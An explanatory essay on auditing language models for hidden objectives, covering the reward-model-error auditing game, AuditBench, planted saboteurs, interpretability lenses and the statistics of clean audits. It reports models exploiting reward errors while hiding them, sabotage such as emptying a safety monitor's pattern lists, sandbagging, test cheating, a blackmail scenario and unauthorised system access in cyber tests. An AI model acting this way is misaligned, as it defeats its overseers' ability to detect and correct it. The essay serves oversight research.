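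The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For instance, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote many documents mentioning these errors, in the style of paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, and many of them cited a fictitious Oxford study. Training on the documents taught Claude that the errors were real. Further training rewarded Claude for exploiting 47 of the errors, and the researchers held back the other five.

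During this second stage, Claude also began to exploit the five errors that nobody had rewarded it for exploiting. In another test, the researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered error, such as a preference for unnecessary code blocks. When they then asked about a different article, Claude sometimes put a pointless code block in its answer. It did this more often when the report attributed the preference to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians, so it wasn't just imitating whatever it had read. Versions that skipped the documents showed much less of both behaviors. An aim of pleasing reward models would produce these results, whereas a list of 47 habits wouldn't.

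To hide the objective, the researchers made one of the 52 errors a very low score for any answer in which Claude admits that such errors shape its answers. They also trained Claude on questions designed to make it confess.

### Four teams and one model

Each team had to explain why the model ended its poems with verses about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. To pass, a team had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of the 52. The teams differed in size and in the kind of access they had.

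| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, then a feature for reward-model errors | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Hints from the model's answers, then a search of the data | 10 |
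| 4 | Conversations only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all solved the problem by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the main training dataset. They could then identify the errors from the documents or ask the model about them.

Team 1 was one researcher, who gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features were active. After going through almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose most activating texts were about reward-model errors. Anthropic later worked out that the researcher would have found this feature much sooner by looking at a different word of the sentence.

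Team 3 had the weights but in practice never looked inside the model. It used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The opening it supplied looked like a private note about what not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study, which gave it terms to search for. (It actually found the documents slightly earlier by searching for an invented person's name, because the language model that wrote them kept reusing the same names.)

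Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, for instance when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each odd behaviour directly.

Three successes out of four do not establish a detection rate of 75%, because the exercise used only one model and the teams differed in almost every respect. Anthropic also expects a real objective to emerge from many influences in training, with no document that explains it, so the search was unrealistically easy in that respect. However, training the model to keep its objective secret may have made it more secretive than real ones.

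### What the feature added

The fastest team used a white-box tool but may not have needed one. After the game, Anthropic tried an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, the search ranked one of the invented documents 20th among millions of texts, without using the audited model. The feature may therefore have responded only to the subject of the sentence, misbehaving AI, and not to anything hidden in the model.

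The results were different when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour. Searching with a chocolate recipe as the query finds only other recipes, but with the sparse autoencoder they got from the recipe to reward-model errors. The autoencoder could connect a behaviour to its cause even when the two had no words in common. However, the researchers already knew the answer, and they aren't sure that a blind auditor would have thought of the same steps.

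The black-box methods worked partly because the model leaked information it was meant to hide. In 11% of its continuations of Team 3's opening, it mentioned reward models or training from human feedback. When the researchers gave the model ordinary text about an assistant with strange behaviours, 11.4% of its continuations revealed important information about the errors. When it wrote the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the conversations revealed such information.

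The hidden objective was much harder to draw out of a later version of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the same invented documents and then more intensively against confession. Afterwards, prefilling the model's replies, having it write the user's side and having it continue ordinary text all revealed almost nothing. But one sparse autoencoder feature still became active whenever the model exploited an error, for example when it added a country's population in brackets or recommended a film. The same feature was active on the invented documents. Another organisation had trained the autoencoder on the original Llama, without these documents.

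This suggests that a white-box tool can still find a trace of a model's secret after the model has stopped revealing it in its answers, but it doesn't show that an auditor would have recognised the trace. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text such as chemistry terms, so an auditor who relied on that description might have overlooked it. The researchers didn't run an auditing game with this model and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

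### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, which makes it hard to collect enough cases to estimate a detection rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), by a partly different group of researchers, replaced the human teams with an AI agent and used 56 models instead of one.

All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, another tries to make users emotionally attached to it, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, the researchers trained four models, two on conversations that demonstrate it and two on documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model then learned to imitate answers that don't confess, while the other also learned from examples of confessions to avoid.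 The second kind of secrecy training was more effective.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and write that model's system prompt, the background instructions for a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the audit counted as successful if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It made 896 attempts in each configuration, 16 for each model.

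| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing ordinary text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three methods, with prompts it had to write itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

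The three best tools were all black-box and relied on a second AI to generate a wide variety of prompts. The same methods were useless when the investigator had to write the prompts itself.

Of the five white-box tools, steering towards honesty did the most harm. This method takes the average difference between honest and dishonest answers and adds it to the model's activations. Steering often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the investigator spent its time pursuing them. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, did better and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

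How the models had learned their behaviour affected the success rate more than any tool did. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger kind. On the first group, the white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the second, they lowered it by 3.8 percentage points, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A single success rate such as 58% is therefore weak evidence of how well an audit would work on a model whose flaw arose in some other way.

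These rates also measure detection of something slightly different from hidden objectives. Favouring Russia is plausibly an aim, but other behaviours on the list, such as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, are closer to habits. The experiment also allows ten guesses, which is generous. Because every model in the set has a planted behaviour, the experiment can't provide a false alarm rate.

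### From evidence to conclusion

A tool can reveal the right evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several causes.

In two thirds of the attempts where the investigator could have had the model continue ordinary text, it never used that option. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

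In other cases, the evidence distracted the investigator from better ideas. Petri holds long conversations with a model and summarises the suspicious ones, but its standard scenarios are mostly about sabotage in high-stakes situations. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. Half of them used their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that investigators without it almost never raised. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified the models that defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for plain chat, but its successes on models with a concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

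The investigator also misread good evidence. One model writes programs that pass tests by including the expected answers, and a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A list of active features doesn't give the auditor the right hypothesis, which is harder to come up with than to check. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may narrow the gap. For now, a detection rate depends on both the tool and whoever uses it, so a better tool may leave the rate unchanged.

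### Three saboteurs and two clean models

In January 2026, Anthropic tested a lighter version of the kind of audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic. Two learned from examples produced by a model told to sabotage subtly, and the third from examples produced by a model told to do as much damage as possible. One of the subtle saboteurs also trained on documents in which Claude had observed serious safety violations at the company, which gave it a motive. None of the three learned to hide from auditors. The researchers also included two models with no sabotage training.

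Petri tested all five models, using about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of more than 97% and each of the others less than 50%.

Some of the evidence was blatant. One model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. Its fix was to make the functions that load patterns of deception and self-preservation return empty lists, so that the monitor would no longer find anything. Another model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and considered whether refusing a suspicious request would earn it enough trust to do more damage later.

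Petri's own report identified only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the overall report left this information out. The average scores of the two subtle saboteurs were no higher than those of the clean models. All five models behaved erratically in many transcripts, which obscured a few clear cases of sabotage. Bowman found those cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including scores for bizarre behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues say the averages would have been enough if the clean models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

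Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging but gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. An audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three in about one game out of 20. The result also applies only to saboteurs that don't conceal what they are doing. Treutlein and colleagues list what they haven't tested, including models that underperform subtly, hide their aims or recognise when they are in an audit.

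In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of ability. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the auditors could not identify these models with black-box access alone. One difficulty in detecting sandbagging is that a single poor answer looks the same whether a model can't do better or won't, whereas deleting a safety check is suspicious on its own.

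### When it helped to look inside

The 2025 game is better evidence for giving auditors a model's training data than for giving them its weights. The only team without the weights failed, but it also lacked the training data, and Team 3 succeeded using only the data and the model's answers. Companies could share their training data with auditors, although a real data set may contain nothing as obvious as a fictitious Oxford study.

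White-box tools have helped most with models trained on documents that described the models' flaws, such as the chocolate-loving model, its replication, and the easier models in AuditBench. Such documents probably make the relevant concept unusually prominent in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. Auditors may have neither advantage when an objective developed gradually.

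In AuditBench, white-box tools did worse than plain chat on the models with stronger secrecy training. So far, then, it doesn't support the idea that white-box tools gain an advantage as models get better at keeping secrets. The replication points toward that idea, but the two results are compatible, because the replication showed only that a trace existed, whereas AuditBench measured whether a trace helped an investigator. White-box tools might improve considerably as researchers learn to present their output better, but black-box methods can improve too, as the generated prompts showed.

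### A lead that behaviour can confirm

None of the successful auditors understood the model in the way the comprehension form of an audit requires. Team 1 never worked out how a request for a recipe leads to chocolate. It found a feature, read the texts that activated it and found the documents. Bowman didn't need to know anything about activations to see that a monitor with empty lists can't detect anything. In one AuditBench case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. The investigator then asked about AI policy until it was clear that the model specifically opposed AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with this tool and 1 of 16 without it. Two of the black-box tools raised the number of successes to 15, so it didn't matter much where the lead came from.

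Even the causal evidence in the 2025 study was useful without the researchers understanding it well. To find out which features lead to a behaviour, Anthropic strengthened and weakened them one at a time and measured how the probability of the behaviour changed. The size of the change was good for finding the features related to reward-model errors, but its direction was often the opposite of what the researchers expected, and they couldn't explain why.

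An auditor needs more than a lead to show that an aim underlies a set of behaviours. Team 4 found many odd behaviours but no explanation that connected them. The other teams found the connection in the training data, which described the errors but contained no demonstrations of some of the behaviours. From the data they learned why the model behaved as it did, but not the mechanism that produced the behaviour. Without such a record, an auditor may have to find the connection inside the model, which could require some understanding of that mechanism.

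### What the view gives up

A supporter of this view can't claim that a model is safe on every input, or that it contains no mechanism for a hidden objective. Nanda explicitly gives up on proving that such a mechanism is absent with current methods. A detection rate is the share of planted flaws that an audit finds. It supports a conclusion about a new model only to the extent that any flaw in that model resembles the planted ones.

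Even an audit with an excellent record against overt saboteurs could clear the model that waits for a bank's signature. Researchers could plant triggers of this kind and measure how often auditors find them. Knowing that rate would help someone decide whether to release a model, but it wouldn't make the audit any better at finding the triggers.

White-box access could matter more here than it has in the games, because an objective might leave a trace in the network even on inputs that don't trigger it. Anthropic gave the chocolate-loving model 100 everyday requests and examined its activations at the marker that comes just before its answer. Of the sparse autoencoder's million features, 83 were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of those were features for reward-model errors. An auditor who read through the 83 would have had a strong lead without seeing any odd recipes. But the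 researchers thought to look there only after noticing one of the features, and this model exploits errors all the time instead of waiting for a signal. For the method to work on a model that waits, the objective would have to be present in the network even when it isn't affecting the model's behavior.

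## Whether an objective is stored in an identifiable part of the model

An objective can leave a trace on inputs that don't trigger it only if the network stores it somewhere. The proposal to rule out a dangerous objective by listing a model's features and checking each one needs the stronger assumption that a complete list would include every objective. If a model can pursue an objective that no single part represents, an auditor could find nothing wrong with any entry on a complete and correctly labelled list and still miss that objective.

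### Reading words the model hasn't said

Some of the best evidence for explicit storage comes from a method that Anthropic published in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it disposes the model to say, now or later. For an activation *h* in a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in *h* would alter the network's last layer, at that point in the text and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers *J*, and then compute

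softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Here *W* is the table the model uses to turn its last layer's output into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading is the list of most probable tokens. Because *J* is an average, it captures what an activation tends to make the model say, not just its effect in one prompt.

Each token therefore has its own direction in the activations. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers call this component the J-space.

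Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the reading, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. To test its role, they replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", and Claude answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions of this kind, such a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time.

Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the network's activity. The researchers built a representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. The outside part was much larger, but swapping it changed the answer on only 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

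Plans can appear there too. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the reading contained "fight", the word that would end the line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". A planned rhyme is a very small goal, but it was in an identifiable place, and changing it there also changed the word before it.

### From words to objectives

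The researchers also applied the lens to the model with a hidden objective from the 2025 auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective.

This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because a reading alone doesn't show that the model's behaviour depends on those words. They might be prominent only because the model had read so many documents about reward models. Results from a second model, which Anthropic had trained to cheat on programming tasks, make this explanation more plausible. When this model began answering ordinary programming requests, the lens found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Many of these words already appeared after the model had read documents about cheating but before it was rewarded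 for cheating.

A word can also appear in the lens readings without the model acting on it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and his plan to shut the assistant down. "Leverage" and "threat" appeared in the readings, as did "fake" and "fictional", but the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The readings gave important evidence about why the model behaved well, but an auditor who treated "leverage" as proof of an aim would have misread the original runs.

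The strongest evidence about a general disposition comes from an experiment on honesty. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then gave it transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. The training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more prominent in the J-space, and removing 176 directions of this kind raised the score to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the version without this training made no difference.

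In a second test, the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive users. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the relevant directions raised it only to 0.23. The removal therefore reversed only part of the improvement, compared with nearly all of it in the first test. The researchers suggest that the rest of the improvement depends on words missing from their list or on changes the lens doesn't capture.

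### Behaviour that bypasses the J-space

The researchers don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space, and some of their results show why. They gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

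The researchers found the same split in a task that required counting. Claude can break lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters are in a line. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not change where it broke the lines. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

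They conclude that a model needs the J-space to use information flexibly, but can perform well-practised tasks without it. The same might be true of well-practised misbehaviour. The chocolate-loving model had plenty of practice at adding chocolate to recipes, but none at exploiting an error it had only just read about in a news article. Its objective might therefore appear in the J-space when it exploits the new error, but not when it adds chocolate to a recipe.

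Information outside the J-space could still be represented explicitly. Other features may well store the line length, for example, and the lens covers only concepts that a single token can name. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a reading that includes "user" and "deceive" could come from a model that intends to deceive the user or from one that suspects the user of deceiving it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, calls the lens imperfect and mentions that Nanda has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

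### Aims that no part represents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett has questioned whether a system that knows or wants something must contain a part that stands for it. Someone who plays chess must in some sense know how a knight moves. They might have memorised the rule and recall it before each move, but then they also need to know how to apply it. If applying each rule required another rule, they would never move the knight. At some point, the player must be disposed to move it correctly without consulting a rule. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit.

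A preference can be tacit in the same way. The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because the positions that follow turn out better on average, some part of the program must record its choice, but there may be no part that represents the reason, which lies in the search as a whole. Many animals likewise behave as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible. They do this through many separate behaviours, and nothing in the animal needs to represent that goal.

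Even explicit parts can be hard to recognise. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, but a counter value of 7 may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. The inputs for which the counter reaches 7 might have nothing in common, so understanding it would require knowing what the program uses it for. Similarly, labels based on the texts that activate a feature most could mislead when the feature's meaning depends on its use. For instance, a feature may seem to be about one narrow subject while a particular circuit uses it only to track whether a noun is singular or plural.

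A longer list of features doesn't solve this problem. A model might represent coloured shapes with six features, three for colours and three for shapes. A sparse autoencoder with room for more entries could learn nine instead, one for each combination. Every label would be accurate, but the list wouldn't show that the model handles colour and shape separately.

These arguments show that an aim could be tacit, but not that language models' aims usually are. They are a reason to doubt that a complete list of features can rule out an objective, but they are no objection to using a feature to find one.

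In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because too many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. But sorting data into two classes is a very simple example of a goal. The experiment also differs from an audit, in which the auditor examines a single network, can watch its activations, and doesn't have to find a pattern that holds across hundreds of separately trained networks.

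Rajcic and Søgaard also describe research on mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells that track how far an animal has got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard say the mice can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. An auditor might similarly find a feature for "nearly finished" that is active during many harmless and harmful tasks, without learning what the model is trying to finish.

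### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Dennett also proposed that a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps people predict what it does, regardless of what is inside it. He calls this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. For example, the best way to predict a chess program is usually to assume that it wants to win and will choose good moves, which works even for people who don't know how the program is built.

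MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. Suppose a goal gives each option *d* a value *U*(*d*). They predict that the system chooses *d* with probability

π<sub>β</sub>(*d*) = *e*<sup>β*U*(*d*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*d*′</sub> *e*<sup>β*U*(*d*′)</sup>

When β is zero, all options are equally likely, and the larger β is, the more reliably the system picks the best one. For a choice between *k* options, the score is the average of

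ln π<sub>β</sub>(*d*) − ln(1/*k*)

over the system's actual choices, with β set to make the average as high as possible. It measures how much better the goal predicts the choices than random guessing does.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 80%. The average of ln π<sub>β</sub> is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

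An auditor could compute such a score without looking inside a model, but would have to choose an outcome to measure, such as getting the cheese. If the model pursues an outcome that nobody thought to measure, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean there is none. A trivial goal can also score highly. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input gets the highest possible score for the goal of writing exactly what it writes. The score also depends on the situations in which the auditor observes the system, and two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations.

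Rajcic and Søgaard object that behaviour doesn't determine how to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. The chocolate-loving model raises the same difficulty. "Exploit these 52 errors" and "get high scores from reward models" are different aims that predict the same behaviour on all 52, so newly reported errors were needed to tell them apart.

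### How several objectives can fit the same tests

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that recommends one of two hotels, A or B. The auditor considers three objectives the chatbot might have, and works out which hotel each objective would lead it to recommend in each of five tests.

| Test | Cheaper hotel | Hotel nearer the station | Hotel that pays more commission | Chatbot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
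| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | B |
| 5 | A | B | B | A |

All three objectives predict every choice in the first three tests. If each assigns +1 to the hotel it favours and −1 to the other, each has the maximum total score of 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08. The fourth test lowers the score for commission to 0.52 and the fifth counts against distance, so only price still predicts every choice.

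But if all five tests were about short stays, the results fit equally well with an objective of recommending the cheaper hotel for short stays and the one that pays more commission for long ones. If there are 20 kinds of request and the auditor has tested five, there are 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, ways of choosing between the hotels in the other 15. All of them are consistent with the tests, and some objective would produce each one. Most of these objectives would be absurdly complicated, so the auditor has good reason to prefer a simple one, but if the model has a hidden objective, the simplest explanation of the tests is wrong.

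More tests can't always distinguish a final aim from a step towards it. Suppose the chatbot did favour commission, but only because commission pays for something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect its real target only through an intermediate result, it appears at least as goal-directed towards that result as towards the target. An auditor could find out that the chatbot seeks commission without learning what the money is for.

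Evidence from training can narrow down the possibilities. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a method, Obj-Disco, that requires access to the reward signal used to train a model and to copies of the model saved during training. It looks for a short list of objectives in plain language, such as conciseness, that together predict the reward. In each round, it finds the inputs where the current list predicts the reward worst. A language model examines how the answers to these inputs changed during training and suggests objectives that might explain the changes. The method keeps the objective that improves the prediction most, provided that other language models can score answers by its description and that the scores follow a regular trend during training.

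For popular open-source reward models, the list captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In a case study, it also revealed an unintended incentive to be more permissive in discussing illegal acts.

This method identifies what training rewarded, which may differ from the objective the model learned. If travellers give high ratings to hotels that are cheap and near the station, a chatbot trained on their ratings could have learned to pursue low prices, a location near the station, or only the ratings themselves. The method also can't detect a plan that the model will carry out only when it sees a bank's signature that never appeared in training, because that plan has no effect on the reward.

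### What the answer changes for an audit

If objectives are always explicit, enumeration can in principle rule out a hidden one, although the auditor still needs a complete list and correct labels. A probe could also detect a hidden objective, given labelled examples. If some objectives are tacit, even a complete list can't rule them out. Comprehension still could, but the auditor would have to explain what the model's parts do together and in which situations, as with the bank's three mortgage rules.

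A property check on outputs doesn't depend on whether an objective is stored in an identifiable part of the model. The proof that no child gets more than 50 milligrams holds whether the decision tree's builder had a bad aim, stored one somewhere in the tree, or had none. For someone who accepts the intentional stance, a model has an aim only if the aim helps to predict what the model does, so ruling out a hidden objective is also a claim about outputs. The no-mechanism reading of a clean result then adds nothing to the every-input reading for the situations the model could face, and looking inside the model is useful only as evidence about how it would behave in those situations.

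An experiment on a model with a planted objective could show whether that objective is explicit. Using only recipes, researchers could find the directions that the model's habit of adding chocolate depends on, and then remove them. If the objective is stored in one place, the model should also stop exploiting reward-model errors when it writes poems or computer code, and stop exploiting errors it has just read about in news articles. Replacing "reward models" with "mathematicians" in that place should make the model favour whatever it believes mathematicians like. If the objective is tacit, each removal should affect only some of these behaviours. The researchers would also have to check that the model can still describe the errors, because they might have removed its knowledge of them instead of its objective.

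The experiment would need a second model for comparison, trained on the same 52 behaviours one at a time, with no documents connecting them. If a method found a single shared objective in both models, the result for the second would be a false positive. The experiment would also need models whose objectives developed gradually, without documents that state them.

If removing the directions had only a partial effect, the objective could be tacit, but the model could also have stored it in several places, or the tool could have found only part of it. If removing them stopped all the behavior the objective produces at once, the objective would be explicit in that model. Enumeration requires every objective a model could have to be explicit, and experiments with planted objectives cannot establish that, however many succeed.

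## How much a clean audit result proves

Once experiments with planted flaws have given an audit a detection rate, Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a probability, gives the chance that a model with a clean result still has a hidden objective. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, *d* the detection rate, and *s* the share of models without hidden objectives that pass. After a clean result, the probability is

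*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*s*]

If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective and the other 900 always pass, an audit with a detection rate of 95% misses 5 of the 100. That leaves 905 models with a clean result, of which 5, or about 0.6%, have a hidden objective. If the detection rate is only 37%, the audit misses just over 63, and the figure is about 6.6%, still not far below the 10% before the audit.

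The 37% comes from Anthropic's saboteur test, in which the auditor caught all three saboteurs, according to Treutlein and colleagues. An audit with detection rate *d* catches three saboteurs in a row with probability *d*<sup>3</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *d* = 0.05<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 0.37, which is the lower limit on the detection rate at 95% confidence. The true rate may well be much higher. Someone who had considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test would now expect the audit to catch 80% of saboteurs. But to raise the lower limit to 95%, the auditor would have to catch 59 in a row.

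| Probability before the audit | After a clean result, if *d* is 37% | If *d* is 80% | If *d* is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 39% | 17% | 5% |

The starting probability matters as much as the audit. Starting at 1% with the weak audit leaves about the same probability of a hidden objective as starting at 10% with the strong one. Nobody has a base rate for hidden objectives, so developers have to argue for a figure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about "very unlikely", partly because of the company's experience with earlier Claude models. Years of useful work without serious harm would be good evidence for this. But some of that experience consists of earlier audits, and if they share a blind spot with the new one, using them to set the starting probability counts the same evidence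 twice. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar worry that evaluators drawn largely from one family of models may agree because they share assumptions.

The calculation also assumes that models without hidden objectives always pass. If half of them failed, a clean result from the 95% audit would leave a 1.1% chance of a hidden objective instead of 0.6%. The outcome may also not be a plain pass or fail. One of the models without sabotage training gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and the auditor still thought there was some chance that it was a saboteur. In a real audit, Anthropic would have followed up such red flags before deciding whether the result was clean.

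### Two thousand clean transcripts

A set of clean transcripts instead limits how often the model misbehaves. Suppose an audit of one model produced 2,100 transcripts, the number Petri generated in the saboteur test, and all were clean. By the 3/*n* rule, this is compatible with misbehaviour in up to 0.14% of transcripts. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 1,400 cases.

Even this limit may be too low, because Petri's transcripts came from only about 700 starting instructions. If a model always reacted to the same instruction in the same way, the auditor would in effect have 700 independent tests, and the limit would be 0.43%, or about 4,300 cases in a million.

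The limit also applies to real use only if the transcripts resemble real use, and Petri deliberately creates unusual situations. Treutlein and colleagues call their prompts "arbitrary and adversarial" and use the scores only to compare models. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the findings of OpenAI's automated auditors also depend on the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

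Provocative prompts are still useful. The two subtle saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of coding tasks from ordinary users, but the audit found several examples from each. A clean result on provocative prompts can therefore be better evidence than a clean result on the same number of everyday conversations, as long as the prompts provoke the right kind of misbehaviour. But nobody can convert that result into a rate of misbehaviour in real use.

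Auditors can also overlook part of the evidence without noticing, and a clean result supports no conclusion about the part they missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, relying on an AI agent's search that missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they included a fourth incident.

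The 3/*n* rule also assumes that someone would recognise misbehaviour in a transcript. A model whose only misbehaviour was doing slightly worse than it could might never produce an incriminating transcript. Auditors would have to examine its average performance over many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

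Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, asked Hubinger whether planted flaws are a good enough stand-in for real ones. He doubted that success on experimental models would justify trusting a method against a deceptive model, which could hide its thinking in ways nobody had considered. Hubinger replied that good enough model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws, could provide a test. But he thought the "sleeper agents" he had helped create, which misbehave when a trigger appears in their input, were nowhere near good enough.

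Another participant in the discussion objected that justified confidence would require a theoretical reason to believe the model organisms cover the ways a model can be deceptive. Researchers base their model organisms and auditing tools on the same understanding of deception, so the kinds of deception the tools miss are likely to be the kinds nobody has thought to plant.

Suppose researchers have model organisms for 80% of the hidden objectives that training might produce, and audits catch 95% of those but only 5% of the rest. The detection rate measured on the model organisms is 95%, but the true rate is 77%. If the prior probability of a hidden objective is 10%, a clean result lowers it to 2.5%, not the 0.6% that the measured rate implies. More than four fifths of the remaining risk comes from objectives that have no model organism. Catching every objective that has one would reduce the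 2.5% only to 2.1%. More experiments with the same model organisms would not reveal that the measured rate is too high.

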